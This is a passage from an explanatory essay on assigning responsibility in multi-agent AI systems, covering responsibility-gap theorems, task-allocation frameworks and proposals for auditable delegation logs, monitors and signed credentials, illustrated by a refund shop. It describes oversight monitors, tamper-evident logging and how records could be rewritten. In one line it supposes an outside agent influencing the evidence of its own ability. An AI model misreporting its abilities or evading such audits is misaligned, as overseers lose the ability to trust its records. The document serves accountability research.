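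When the shop pays, either agent could have stopped the payment. When the analyst rejects a claim, the customer gets nothing. Neither agent could have guaranteed payment in that case, because the analyst could only have passed the claim to the reviewer, who might have rejected it.

This verdict is strange if the claim was valid and the analyst rejected it carelessly. The theorems concern only one notion of responsibility, and it is disputed. Logicians also use another, "seeing to it", under which an agent is responsible if its own action guaranteed the outcome, and the analyst would be responsible in that sense. Naumov and Tao cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for their principle, but he stated it in order to attack it. He thought that someone who freely does wrong can be responsible even if something else would have made him do it anyway.

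The pattern gets worse in longer chains. If five agents handle a payment in turn and each can halt it, all five are responsible for every payment that goes through. If any of the first four halts a payment, no agent is responsible for the halt. The refund shop works this way if each of its agents can refuse to continue.

### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a point in the tree if it can guarantee any of the possible outcomes from there. A mechanism is an elected dictatorship if every path passes through a point that has a dictator. The dictator is "elected" because the agents' earlier moves determine who it is. The main theorem is that every mechanism free of diffusion is an elected dictatorship.

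The payment example contains the main idea of the proof. Naumov and Tao first simplify the tree without changing what each agent can guarantee, for instance by merging consecutive forks that belong to the same agent. Suppose that in the simplified tree one agent can either end the matter by rejecting a payment or pass it to another agent, which may pay. If the second agent pays, both agents could have prevented the payment. A mechanism without diffusion therefore can't let any agent end the matter early while leaving others a choice. A similar problem arises if one branch leads to a part of the tree where payment is impossible and another leads to an agent that can pay. So every agent that makes a final choice must be able to choose any outcome, which makes it a dictator.

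The converse is false. Naumov and Tao treat the US Congress as a single agent. It can block a bill by rejecting it or make it law by overriding a veto, so it is a dictator from the start. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because each could have made it law.

With two agents, a mechanism free of diffusion must have a dictator from the beginning. The agents are in effect competing to become the dictator, and one of them always has a winning strategy. That agent is responsible for every outcome, so the other can't be responsible for any. For example, an analyst and a reviewer can't share a payment decision so that both have real power and just one is always responsible.

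A third agent makes this possible. Suppose a sorter sends each payment to either the analyst or the reviewer, and whichever agent receives it decides alone. If the analyst receives a payment and approves it, the analyst is responsible because it could have rejected the payment. The reviewer had no say, and the sorter couldn't have guaranteed a rejection, because the reviewer might have approved the payment too. So exactly one agent is responsible on every path, although neither the analyst nor the reviewer is a dictator from the start.

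The companion paper *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies gaps in mechanisms with two outcomes and also allows agents to move at the same time. If every agent knows all the earlier moves, a mechanism has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. When agents take turns, removing diffusion also removes gaps, because the path always includes a dictator who could have chosen otherwise.

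### Why the sorter escapes

The sorter is never responsible for an outcome on this definition, even if it sends every suspicious payment to an analyst that approves everything. The definition requires that the sorter could have guaranteed the payment was stopped, and sending it to the careful reviewer would very probably have stopped it, but not certainly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to hold allocators to account, because choosing the wrong agent is the mistake an allocator makes.

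An allocator that could have done a job itself remains responsible for the outcome after delegating it. Naumov and Tao give the example of a dean who can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is responsible, since none could have guaranteed either result alone. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided otherwise. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator that could have processed a refund itself remains responsible after delegating the work, while one that can only forward claims does not.

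The shop could therefore give its sorter more power, such as holding payments. The sorter would then be responsible for every bad payment it let through. But the agent that approved the payment would be responsible too, so responsibility would again be diffused. And if the sorter held a valid payment, nobody would be responsible.

The shop could also describe the outcomes in more detail. Suppose it distinguishes "paid after a check of the amount" from "paid without one", and only the expensive policy agent checks amounts. The orchestrator is responsible for payment without a check because it could have prevented that outcome by choosing the expensive agent. The cheap agent is also responsible, because it could have refused to approve the payment. As with Thompson's oil spill, someone is responsible under the narrower description. An allocator can share responsibility for an outcome on this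 definition, but it can't easily be the only one responsible unless it controls the outcome.

I would conclude from this that whoever runs the sorter should have to answer directly for its choices, as well as for what happens to the payments. This conclusion is not part of the theorem.

### What the order of work changes

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider agents that each act once, in a fixed order, and are responsible only for breaches of a stated rule. If the rule is "never pay an invalid claim", the analyst's rejections no longer leave a gap because they don't breach the rule. Diffusion remains when the analyst and reviewer let an invalid claim through. The gap remains if the rule is "always pay a valid claim".

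Changing the order in which agents choose can leave only one of them responsible. In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each chooses red, white or blue, and they are disqualified because all three pick different colours. If they choose at the same time, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible because either could have matched her. If the men choose first and Ann last, only Ann is responsible, because she could have copied one of them, while neither man could have guaranteed a match.

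Having agents act in turn doesn't always leave one agent responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, neither party could have guaranteed clemency, and the same problem would arise if the governor went first. If responsibility is diffused when everyone acts at once, no order can remove that diffusion. For example, if fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, and both do, each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, whichever acted first.

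The proofs also yield a test, which follows each path until it reaches an agent that can ensure compliance whatever happens later. Every breach has exactly one responsible agent only if that agent's choice settles whether the rule is kept. If a later agent can still affect whether the rule is kept, there will be diffusion somewhere. If a path ends in a breach without reaching an agent that could ensure compliance, there is a gap. A shop that wants exactly one responsible agent therefore can't add a check that could still affect compliance after an agent that was able to ensure it.

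Running this test on a large system is hard. Three agents with two choices each have eight combinations of choices, but 40 such agents have more than a trillion. Jiang and Naumov studied how hard the problem is when the rule is written as a compact logical formula instead of a list of every combination. Testing for freedom from diffusion is what complexity theorists call Π₂-complete. A typical Π₂ question is whether, for every x, there is a y that makes a formula true. Testing for freedom from gaps is Π₃-complete, and a typical Π₃ question is whether, for every x, there is a y that makes the formula true for every z. Testing for both at once is only Π₂-complete, which surprised Jiang and Naumov.

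Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every problem of either kind. This limit concerns the worst cases, so an operator with four agents and a simple rule can still check it by hand. Jiang and Naumov cite Shi's earlier finding that a computer can check for gaps efficiently if it has the whole decision tree.

### How a task creates a duty

The work described so far identifies who could have prevented an outcome but does not consider whose job it was. *Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020) presents TasCore, a framework that first assigns tasks and later determines who is responsible for the ones left undone.

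TasCore treats the overall goal as a list of requirements and assigns each one to a group that can ensure it and has no unnecessary members. The group must also know enough to succeed, so its strategy can't depend on differences its members can't see. If two groups share members, the groups together must be able to meet both requirements. After the assignment, each group is responsible for its requirement until it is met.

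In their example, parents ask Alex, Bob and Cathy to organise a picnic. If the parents assign the driving to Cathy, who has no licence, they can't reasonably blame her for not driving. If they assign the food to Alex, Bob isn't responsible for it, however well he cooks. Responsibility for a task therefore requires both being assigned it and being able to do it.

TasCore divides a group's responsibility among its members by the Shapley value, a method from game theory. If the children join one at a time, each child's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that child's arrival completes the responsible group. If the parents assigned the food jointly to Alex and Bob and there is no food, each of the two has a share of 1/2, because whichever joins later completes the group. Cathy never completes it, so her share is 0.

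These conditions can also be used to judge an allocator. TasCore counts an allocation as valid only if the overall goal would be met once every agent had done its tasks. The refund shop needs the amount paid to match the amount owed, but its rule doesn't assign that check to any agent for claims up to $250. The allocation was therefore invalid, even though the cheap policy agent did its task. Adding the check to that task wouldn't have been enough if the agent couldn't see the invoice.

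Yazdanpanah and colleagues don't give the allocator a share of responsibility, and they assume it has perfect information about the agents' abilities and knowledge. Still, an auditor could check whether the allocator assigned every requirement, and whether each went to agents that could meet it. She would need the allocation record and evidence of what the agents could do at the time.

### Dividing a team's failure

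*Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, 2021) presents a later method that deals with backup teams. Under its definition, a team is accountable for an undelivered task if it had been assigned the task, the task was due, and the team was able to deliver it at some point after the assignment. The team must also contain no smaller team that meets the same conditions.

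In one example, a vaccination project needs six units of vaccine, and three delivery agents can carry five, three and two units. The project assigns the delivery to a team of the first and second agents, and also to a backup team of the first and third. If the vaccine doesn't arrive, both teams are accountable. The method gives each team half of the accountability and divides that half equally among its members. The first agent belongs to both teams, so it gets 1/2 in total, and the others get 1/4 each. Once the accountable teams are known, calculating the shares takes time proportional to the size of the input.

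The timing of task assignments also affects who is accountable. If the injections are to be assigned only after delivery, and delivery fails, the injection team isn't accountable for the missing injections. If all six agents are assigned the whole project at the start, they are together accountable for both the delivery and the injections under the weaker version of the definition, which allows unnecessary members. A broad assignment therefore makes more agents accountable without changing what anyone did.

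I think the shares measure how much the project relied on each agent and shouldn't be used to measure fault. Suppose the first agent arrives with its five units and the other two don't arrive. The first agent still gets a share of 1/2, because the method depends only on which teams had the task and could have delivered it.

### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a measure that does depend on what each agent did. An agent that caused the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent alone. An agent that didn't cause the outcome has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any other supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins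 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1.

The two methods give different results for the missing vaccine:

| What happened | Method | First agent (5 units) | Second agent (3 units) | Third agent (2 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delivers | Team shares | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nobody delivers | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the first agent delivers | Team shares | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
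| Only the first agent delivers | Degree of responsibility | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody delivers, the first agent would have needed one of the others to deliver too to reach six units, and each of the others would have needed the first. Each agent needed one other agent to act differently, so each has a degree of 1/2. If only the first agent delivers, either of the others could have completed the order by delivering. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill.

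This measure also assigns responsibility to the sorter. Suppose the sorter sent a bad payment to the analyst, which approved it. If the reviewer would have rejected the payment, changing the sorter's choice alone would have stopped it, so the sorter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the reviewer would have approved it too, that decision would also have to change, and the sorter's degree is 1/2. An investigator therefore needs to know what the reviewer would have done, which she can sometimes find out by giving the reviewer the same payment in a test.

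Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his average degree of responsibility across the situations he thought possible. Blame can also be calculated from what someone should have known, so the manager who set the $250 threshold could be to blame even if nobody had warned her.

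There is some evidence that these degrees match how people assign responsibility. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group who had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the participants' judgements better than a simple test of whether each person's action had changed the result, and better than a model based on how far off each person's count was. These experiments measure how people judge responsibility, which may differ from how they should. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to an agent, both of which seem necessary for moral judgements.

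### The assumptions behind the theorems

The diffusion theorem assumes that agents take turns. If three models vote on a payment at the same time and the majority wins, no model can guarantee a result alone. Nobody is ever responsible, so there is neither diffusion nor a dictator. If the models vote in turn and can see the earlier votes, some sequences of votes lead to diffusion and others to responsibility gaps. An operator could therefore change who is responsible by changing when each model sees the others' answers.

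The theorem also assumes perfect information. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob can't tell which is which. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but it would be unfair to blame him for not doing so. For an agent to be responsible, they therefore also require that the agent know which strategy would work. With this requirement, the mechanisms without gaps no longer exactly match the elected dictatorships, but fall between two variants of that class.

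If the payment agent's job in the lamp case was to pay the correct amount, it was in Bob's position. It could have paid $240, but nothing on the form showed that this was the right figure. However, it could have prevented any overpayment by refusing to pay anyone. That would have ruined the shop, but the definition doesn't account for the harm prevention would have done, so the agent would count as responsible for the overpaid $240.

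An investigator also needs a complete list of each agent's possible moves. This is easy to write for a reviewer that can only approve or reject. A language-model agent that can send emails, write code and call other agents has no such list, so the investigator has to decide which of its possible actions to include in the tree. That choice may affect which agent is found responsible.

### The case for double checks

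If the theorem were the only consideration, the shop would let one agent decide each payment alone, but people add a second check because a single agent can be wrong. If the analyst and the reviewer each miss 5% of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of bad payments get past both. The benefit is smaller if the two agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

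The US rule for launching Minuteman missiles spreads responsibility across several people for the sake of safety. After the president orders a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. All three people are responsible for a launch, since each could have prevented it. If the president doesn't order one, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because the president couldn't have guaranteed that both officers would obey. This is sensible if an unwanted launch is much worse than a missed one.

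Chockler and Halpern argue that a system tolerates faults when no component has a high degree of responsibility for its working properly. Suppose any of three checkers can block a payment, and all three block a fraudulent one. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the payment would still have been blocked if two had failed. But if a fraudulent payment gets past all three, each has a degree of 1, because any of them could have stopped it alone.

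Diffusion doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility in the formal sense. The worry is that it may change behaviour, with each party leaving the problem to the others and then blaming them afterwards. Naumov and Tao cite research on people to support this, but their theorem can't establish whether AI agents do the same. Ownership also matters. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If one shop owns both the analyst and the reviewer, the customer knows whom to complain to, whichever agent made the mistake. If two firms own them, each can blame the other, and how they share liability becomes a legal question.

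A shop can keep the second check and still make it easier to determine who failed. It could make the analyst responsible for checking the amount and the reviewer for checking the customer's identity, while letting either reject a payment for any reason. Either could then stop a payment of the wrong amount, but only the analyst would have a duty to check it. If the shop wants both agents to check the amount, this division doesn't work, and the shop should instead record that both have the duty and name a person who answers for the pair.

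## Design proposals for auditable delegation

Several designs published in 2026 specify what a multi-agent system should store about each delegated task so that an outsider can check the assignment and find out who is accountable for it. The papers report tests of some parts of these designs and offer only arguments for others.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that an agent system can't be accountable unless it is auditable. They work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to deliver, and each part of the verdict gives them one condition:

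| Condition | What the auditor must establish | A log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the system did | It shows a database query, but not what the query asked for or returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to the action | It shows an email going out, but not that a check had blocked an earlier draft |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | It shows a payment, but has no field for the approval that the rule requires |
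| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the acting agent back to whoever made the request | It shows which agent called a service, but not which agent gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the log | Staff can edit entries without leaving a mark |

Most of the conditions have numerical scores. Suppose the refund shop logs all ten of its handovers, but records only two of the four fields an auditor needs for each. It records the agent and the time, but not the amount or the rule version. It scores 10/10 for covering its actions and 1/2 for the fidelity of its records. A system counts as auditable if every score reaches a threshold. Nian and colleagues let operators set the thresholds and give no guidance on how to do so, so two operators could both call their systems auditable while applying very different standards.

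Gaps in a log are hard to interpret. If a log shows no reassignment, either the task stayed with one agent or the system failed to record a switch. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For allocation, the orchestrator could write "earlier assignment: none" when it first assigns a task.

### How one missing field can block an audit

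Suppose the shop's policy is to send every claim above $250 to the expensive policy agent. To check this, an auditor needs to know the amount the orchestrator used and the agent it chose. If the log has no field for the amount, she can't tell whether the policy was followed. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable, and adding more entries in the same format wouldn't help.

A policy π requires a set of fields F. If any field in F is missing from every logged step that could bear on π, then π is undecidable from that log. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep. The proof takes only a few lines because, by definition, a policy is decidable only if the log supplies every field in F.

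The definition is slightly too strict. The policy allows a claim of any amount to go to the expensive agent, so the auditor could clear such a claim without knowing the amount. She would still need the amount to clear a claim that went to the cheap agent. The converse of the result doesn't hold, because a log may have a field for the amount but contain a false figure or leave the field blank for the disputed claim.

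Operators should therefore write down the questions they expect to face before they design the log. This works for what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check mechanically. A policy such as "send each claim to the most suitable agent" is outside their framework until someone defines "suitable".

### What the figures show about allocation

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools they built themselves. Agent Audit, a program that scans code without running it, found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

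The scan looked for security faults and didn't count missing allocation records, so these figures are only limited, indirect evidence about allocation. Nian and colleagues plausibly argue that security faults and missing records are connected, because a system whose agents don't authenticate each other can't reliably show which agent did what. The raw count may also overstate the number of security faults. When they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, the tool produced 680 findings but automatically classified 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plug-ins.

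Aegis intercepts each call an agent makes to a tool and checks it before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed log entry that includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and only 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of the response time.

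Aegis therefore shows that checking and protecting records of tool calls takes little time, excluding any wait for a human reviewer. It would let the refund shop prove that its payment agent paid $480. But Aegis records only which agent made the call and in which session, not the full delegation chain. If an orchestrator handed out work through tool calls, Aegis could presumably log those handovers just as quickly, but the experiment didn't test this. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a shop making 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms.

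The last tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent generates, and an auditor with the right key can use the pattern to tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its attribution score was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods scored 0% to 4.2%.

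This could help identify which agent wrote a misleading report, provided the operator had built in the pattern beforehand. A form with one wrong number probably contains too little text for this to work. More importantly for allocation, knowing who wrote a text doesn't reveal who assigned the work. The tool can recover the order of the passages in a final text, but not which agents communicated with each other. Later analysis also can't restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace. Nian and colleagues haven't yet combined their tools to audit one system from start to finish.

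### A graph of the work as well as the messages

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes iCORE, a record that covers whether an agent was a suitable choice. The record consists of two graphs and a map between them.

The graph of interactions records each observable action, its output, such as a message or a test result, and the later actions that used that output. The graph of work lists each piece of work the task requires, with its status, assignee and links to other work. The map records which action changed which piece of work, the kind of change, and the evidence for it. An agent's private reasoning can serve as evidence only if it has an observable effect.

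In the lamp case, a log of messages would show the claim passing from agent to agent with nothing obviously wrong. If the shop had listed "compare the amount with the invoice" as required work, the graph of work would have shown that check as open and unassigned, and iCORE wouldn't have accepted the task as complete. But the operator has to specify what counts as valid evidence and how the system recognises required work, so if nobody at the shop had thought of the amount check, iCORE would probably have missed it too.

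An assignment is auditable in iCORE only if four things agree: the action that made it, the work and assignee listed in the graph of work, the label that identifies the action as an assignment, and the evidence that the agent was capable. If the graph lists the policy agent as responsible for checking amounts but no action gave it that job, the assignment isn't auditable. An assignment also isn't auditable if the only evidence of the agent's ability is its own unsupported claim.

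Stability is a separate property that limits how much better the alternatives to the chosen agent can be. The operator gives each agent m a value v(m, q) between 0 and 1 for each piece of work q. This value can combine the agent's chance of success with its speed, cost and risk. An assignment to agent a is stable if v(m, q) − v(a, q) ≤ ε for every other agent m that could feasibly do the work, where ε is a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 0.05, assigning a claim to an agent with a value of 0.90 is stable if the best alternative has a value of 0.93, but not if it has 0.97.

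For completed work, iCORE uses the values from just before the assignment. If later tests showed that the expensive policy agent was much better than anyone had thought, the earlier choice would still count as stable. This suits an inquiry into responsibility because it judges whoever made the choice by what the records showed at the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an operator could raise the average value by reassigning all the work. Each stable assignment could improve by at most ε and each unstable one by at most 1. If a share s of the work, by weight, has stable assignments, the average could therefore rise by at most εs + (1 − s). With a margin ε of 0.05, the limit is 0.24 when 80% of the work is stable and 0.05 when all of it is.

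The test assesses each task separately, so it can make a good overall allocation look bad. In the earlier least-cost example, agent X had the lowest cost for all three tasks but could do only one, so the best plan gave the other two to Y and Z. If value depended on cost and the margin were small, both of those assignments would count as unstable unless the record showed that X was unavailable. An auditor therefore needs to know which agents were available as well as how well each could do the task.

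### Testing iCORE

iCORE-Audit adds a monitor that can step in. It checks each proposed change to the state of the work and refuses to commit any change that lacks evidence. If it finds a clearly better agent for a task, or the work stalls, it sends a diagnosis to an agent with the authority to fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this the "responsible" agent, but they mean that it has the power to make repairs, not that it is to blame. Before the repair, the monitor fixes the list of affected work, so that the agents can't raise their score by deleting a difficult task.

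The experiments used six kinds of structured task, such as solving the parts of a problem and combining the results, or matching four jobs to the agents best at them. Each task had three agents. In 540 simulated runs, a small neural network chose the agents' actions, and the researchers introduced faults such as missing evidence, delayed checks, and assignments to the least capable agent. In another 108 runs, covering three of the tasks, a language model chose the actions.

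They compared iCORE-Audit with five alternatives. The version of iCORE that only observes sees the same complete record but never intervenes. Process quality is the average of two shares: work whose recorded state has proper evidence, and work with a stable assignment. Final performance is the share of required work that ended up correct, by weight. All scores are out of 100:

| Monitor | Process quality, simulated | Final performance, simulated | Process quality, language model | Final performance, language model |
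|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 35.6 |
| Sees interactions only | 68.0 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 35.6 |
| Sees work only | 73.8 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 49.5 |
| Judge that reads the trace | 68.6 | 67.1 | 58.6 | 35.6 |
| iCORE, observing only | 68.4 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 35.6 |
| iCORE-Audit | 79.9 | 78.9 | 85.0 | 66.7 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise iCORE-Audit's gains over the observing version, which never intervenes and so scored the same as no monitor at all. In the simulated runs, process quality rose by 11.5 points and final performance by 15.1. With the language model, they rose by 26.4 and 31.0. Compared with the best other alternative for each measure and setting, iCORE-Audit gained about 6 points in process quality and 12 in final performance in the simulated runs, and about 17 in both with the language model. These smaller gains were still statistically significant.

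The detection tests are more relevant to accountability. The monitor given only the interactions missed every poor assignment, because a log of messages doesn't show how good the other agents were. The monitor given only the work found every poor assignment but missed every claim that lacked evidence. With the complete record, iCORE found both kinds of fault without error. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers defined both faults in terms of that record, but the tests show what each partial log leaves out.

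Checking evidence also seems to have helped more than reassigning work. iCORE-Audit scored 100 for final performance in a simulated test with several kinds of fault. It scored 94.4 without its advice on assignments and 69.4 with only that advice.

The value of the stability test depends on accurate estimates of ability. When the researchers shuffled the agents' declared abilities, process quality barely changed, from 81.8 to 82.5, but final performance fell from 100 to 83.3. An auditor who looked only at the process score would have missed the drop. The least-cost example had the same problem, because the calculation was correct but used a false cost.

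The language-model runs were also quite limited. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is very small, and it chose from a list of prepared actions instead of solving the tasks itself. Each monitor had only 18 runs with it. Finally, Zhang and colleagues assume all the agents cooperate and don't act strategically, which is reasonable if one shop owns them all. The experiments didn't include an outside agent that earns money from each job and so has a reason to influence the evidence of its own ability.

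### Delegation between strangers

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues consider open markets in which agents with different owners hire one another. They propose a framework but report no experiments, so their claims rest on argument and on research into human organisations.

Under one proposed framework, an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked with an available test. For example, deciding whether to refund a customer for a broken lamp could become separate checks of the date, the item and the amount. Whether the customer broke the lamp herself is harder to split into parts an agent can test. For subjective work, the framework relies on panels that settle disputes.

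When a task is split, every part can pass its check while nobody checks the amount. The framework therefore also needs Yazdanpanah and colleagues' condition that the parts together meet the overall goal.

When a task passes from A to B and from B to C, A often can't observe C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should check C's work and send A a signed report, which might include a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. The signature proves that B made the report, but not that 0.87 was a fair score. A has to trust B's methods for that, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify them.

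A long chain would still leave the customer many steps removed from whoever made the mistake. The framework therefore adds "liability firebreaks", points set in the contracts where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for new authority. The customer then has one party to claim against, even if several agents could have prevented the loss. But this works only if the agent's owner can pay and the requests for new authority are infrequent enough that the human reads them before approving.

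For a short, predictable and unimportant task, negotiating, writing a contract and checking the result may cost more than the task is worth. Tomašev and colleagues therefore accept a "complexity floor" below which these steps aren't worthwhile. The shop's $250 line is roughly a floor of this kind, and the lamp claim fell below it. An operator that looks at claims one by one may overlook the total cost of thousands of small mistakes. The framework partly addresses this by proposing that regulators require checks for some classes of task, including financial transactions, whatever their size. The Aegis results also suggest that a shop could keep a basic record of small tasks even when a full contract would cost too much.

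### Fixed rules and changing assignments

Tomašev and colleagues claim that present systems use "static, opaque heuristics" that would probably fail in open markets. During a task, a service may go offline, computing may become more expensive, an urgent job may arrive, or an agent may stop responding or exceed its budget. They want the delegating agent to monitor the work continuously and switch agents when another would do better by enough to justify switching.

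These are good reasons to let assignments change, but they don't show that the rule has to change. "If the agent hasn't replied in 30 seconds, give the task to the next one on the list" is a fixed rule that handles failures. An auction can also run under fixed rules even if a different agent wins every day. An open rule solves the problem of opacity, which is separate from the problem of being static. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on organisations which holds that rigid procedures suit stable conditions and flexible ones suit uncertain conditions. A shop with three agents and a steady flow of refunds may do well with a fixed assignment table.

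A system that continually reassigns tasks can stay auditable if it records each switch as a new assignment. Suppose a policy agent stops responding while handling a $900 claim, and a backup takes over. The new record should identify the earlier assignment, what triggered the switch and what unfinished work the backup received. Without that last item, an investigator might blame the backup for a figure that came from the first agent.

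Auditing is harder if the orchestrator constantly updates its estimates of how good each agent is. The auditor needs the estimates from the moment of the switch, as with a router whose scores change. iCORE keeps these estimates for its own assignments. If the market spans several firms, each may hold only part of this information. One unsolved problem Nian and colleagues list is how several firms could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

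The framework also includes measures to prevent instability, such as a waiting period before agents can bid for a task again and higher fees for frequent switches. Tomašev and colleagues want these measures to stop a task from bouncing between mediocre agents, but the measures would also leave an auditor with fewer switches to examine. The framework lets the system reassign a task automatically when it can undo the failure. If it can't and the task is important, as would often be true of payments, the system must stop or call a person.

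### Signed permission to act

A slow agent may finish after its replacement has started. If the shop reassigns a refund and the first payment agent then resumes, the customer could get her money twice. The shop can prevent this by cancelling the first agent's permission when it gives the job to the second.

Signed delegation credentials are one way to manage such permissions. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, which is created from a cryptographic key. The agent proves it controls the key by signing messages. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent. A delegation credential ties the agent's authority to a human and limits how long that authority lasts. The proposal also links an agent's identity to its underlying model and usual behaviour, which makes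 it harder to swap in another model under the same name.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest permission tokens that each agent in a chain can narrow but not widen. In the lamp case, the orchestrator could have given the payment agent a token for "claim 7731, up to $240". The payment system would have rejected the $480 payment, even though no agent had compared the amounts. Tomašev and colleagues found little support for such tokens in common standards. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, has no built-in way to limit a caller to part of what a tool does. A2A, which Google introduced for communication between agents, has no standard field for a chain of signatures.

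A credential shows that an agent had permission to act, but not that it was a good choice or did the work well. The cheap policy agent could have had a valid credential for checking dates.

### A sample record for the refund

The table below shows what the orchestrator could have recorded when it gave the lamp claim to the cheap policy agent. The details are invented, and the fields combine ideas from all these proposals.

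| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and link | 90412, with the hash of record 90411 | Has anyone altered or removed an earlier record? |
| Time | 14 March, 10:02:17 | Which rule was in force, and what could the orchestrator have known? |
| Original request | Customer's refund claim 7731 | Who started the delegation chain? |
| Assigned by | Orchestrator, version 3.2, run by the shop | Which agent made the choice, and who runs it? |
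| Task | Confirm that the claim is in time and that the item qualifies | What was the chosen agent's duty? |
| Required checks with no assignee | Amount against invoice | What did the allocation leave out? |
| Input to the rule | $240.00, from the customer's message | Which figure decided the choice, and where did it come from? |
| Rule | Refund table, version 7: claims up to $250 go to the cheap policy agent | Did the orchestrator follow the rule? |
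| Owner of the rule | Operations manager | Who must explain the threshold? |
| Available agents | Cheap policy agent, expensive policy agent | Could another agent have done the job? |
| Evidence of ability | Cheap agent: correct on 988 of 1,000 test claims for dates and items, never tested on amounts | Was there good reason to trust the agent with this task? |
| Agent chosen | Cheap policy agent, version 5.1, run by the shop | Who had the task? |
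| Permission | Read the order date and item, approve or reject claim 7731, expires at 10:12 | What could the agent see and do? |
| Earlier assignment | None | Did the task change hands? |
| Signature | Orchestrator's key | Who wrote this record? |

The orchestrator signs the record before the policy agent starts work, so the result has to go in a later record that refers back to this one. An auditor would probably begin with the $480 payment and follow the references back to record 90412. There she would see that the orchestrator had applied the rule correctly to $240, a figure from the customer's message, and that no agent was required to compare the amount with the invoice. She would know to ask the operations manager about both. The reading agent's record would show that it had put $480 on the form.

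The field for unassigned checks is the most useful one here, but also the hardest to fill in, because the shop first needs a list of everything a refund requires. A system with such a list could refuse to pay the refund until every check was assigned to an agent, which would be better than only recording the gap.

The record can't show whether $250 was a sensible threshold or why the reading agent picked the wrong figure. The signature shows which key signed the entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. If the shop controls the key, it could rewrite the whole series of records and sign them again. It could let its auditor detect this by sending the auditor the latest hash every day, because a rewritten series would no longer match. The shop can't fix the problem afterwards, since a signature added in June can't show whether someone changed the records in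 March.

### Records that reveal too much

A log like this also links each customer to a purchase, a complaint and a sum of money, and a medical or legal service would record far more sensitive facts. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

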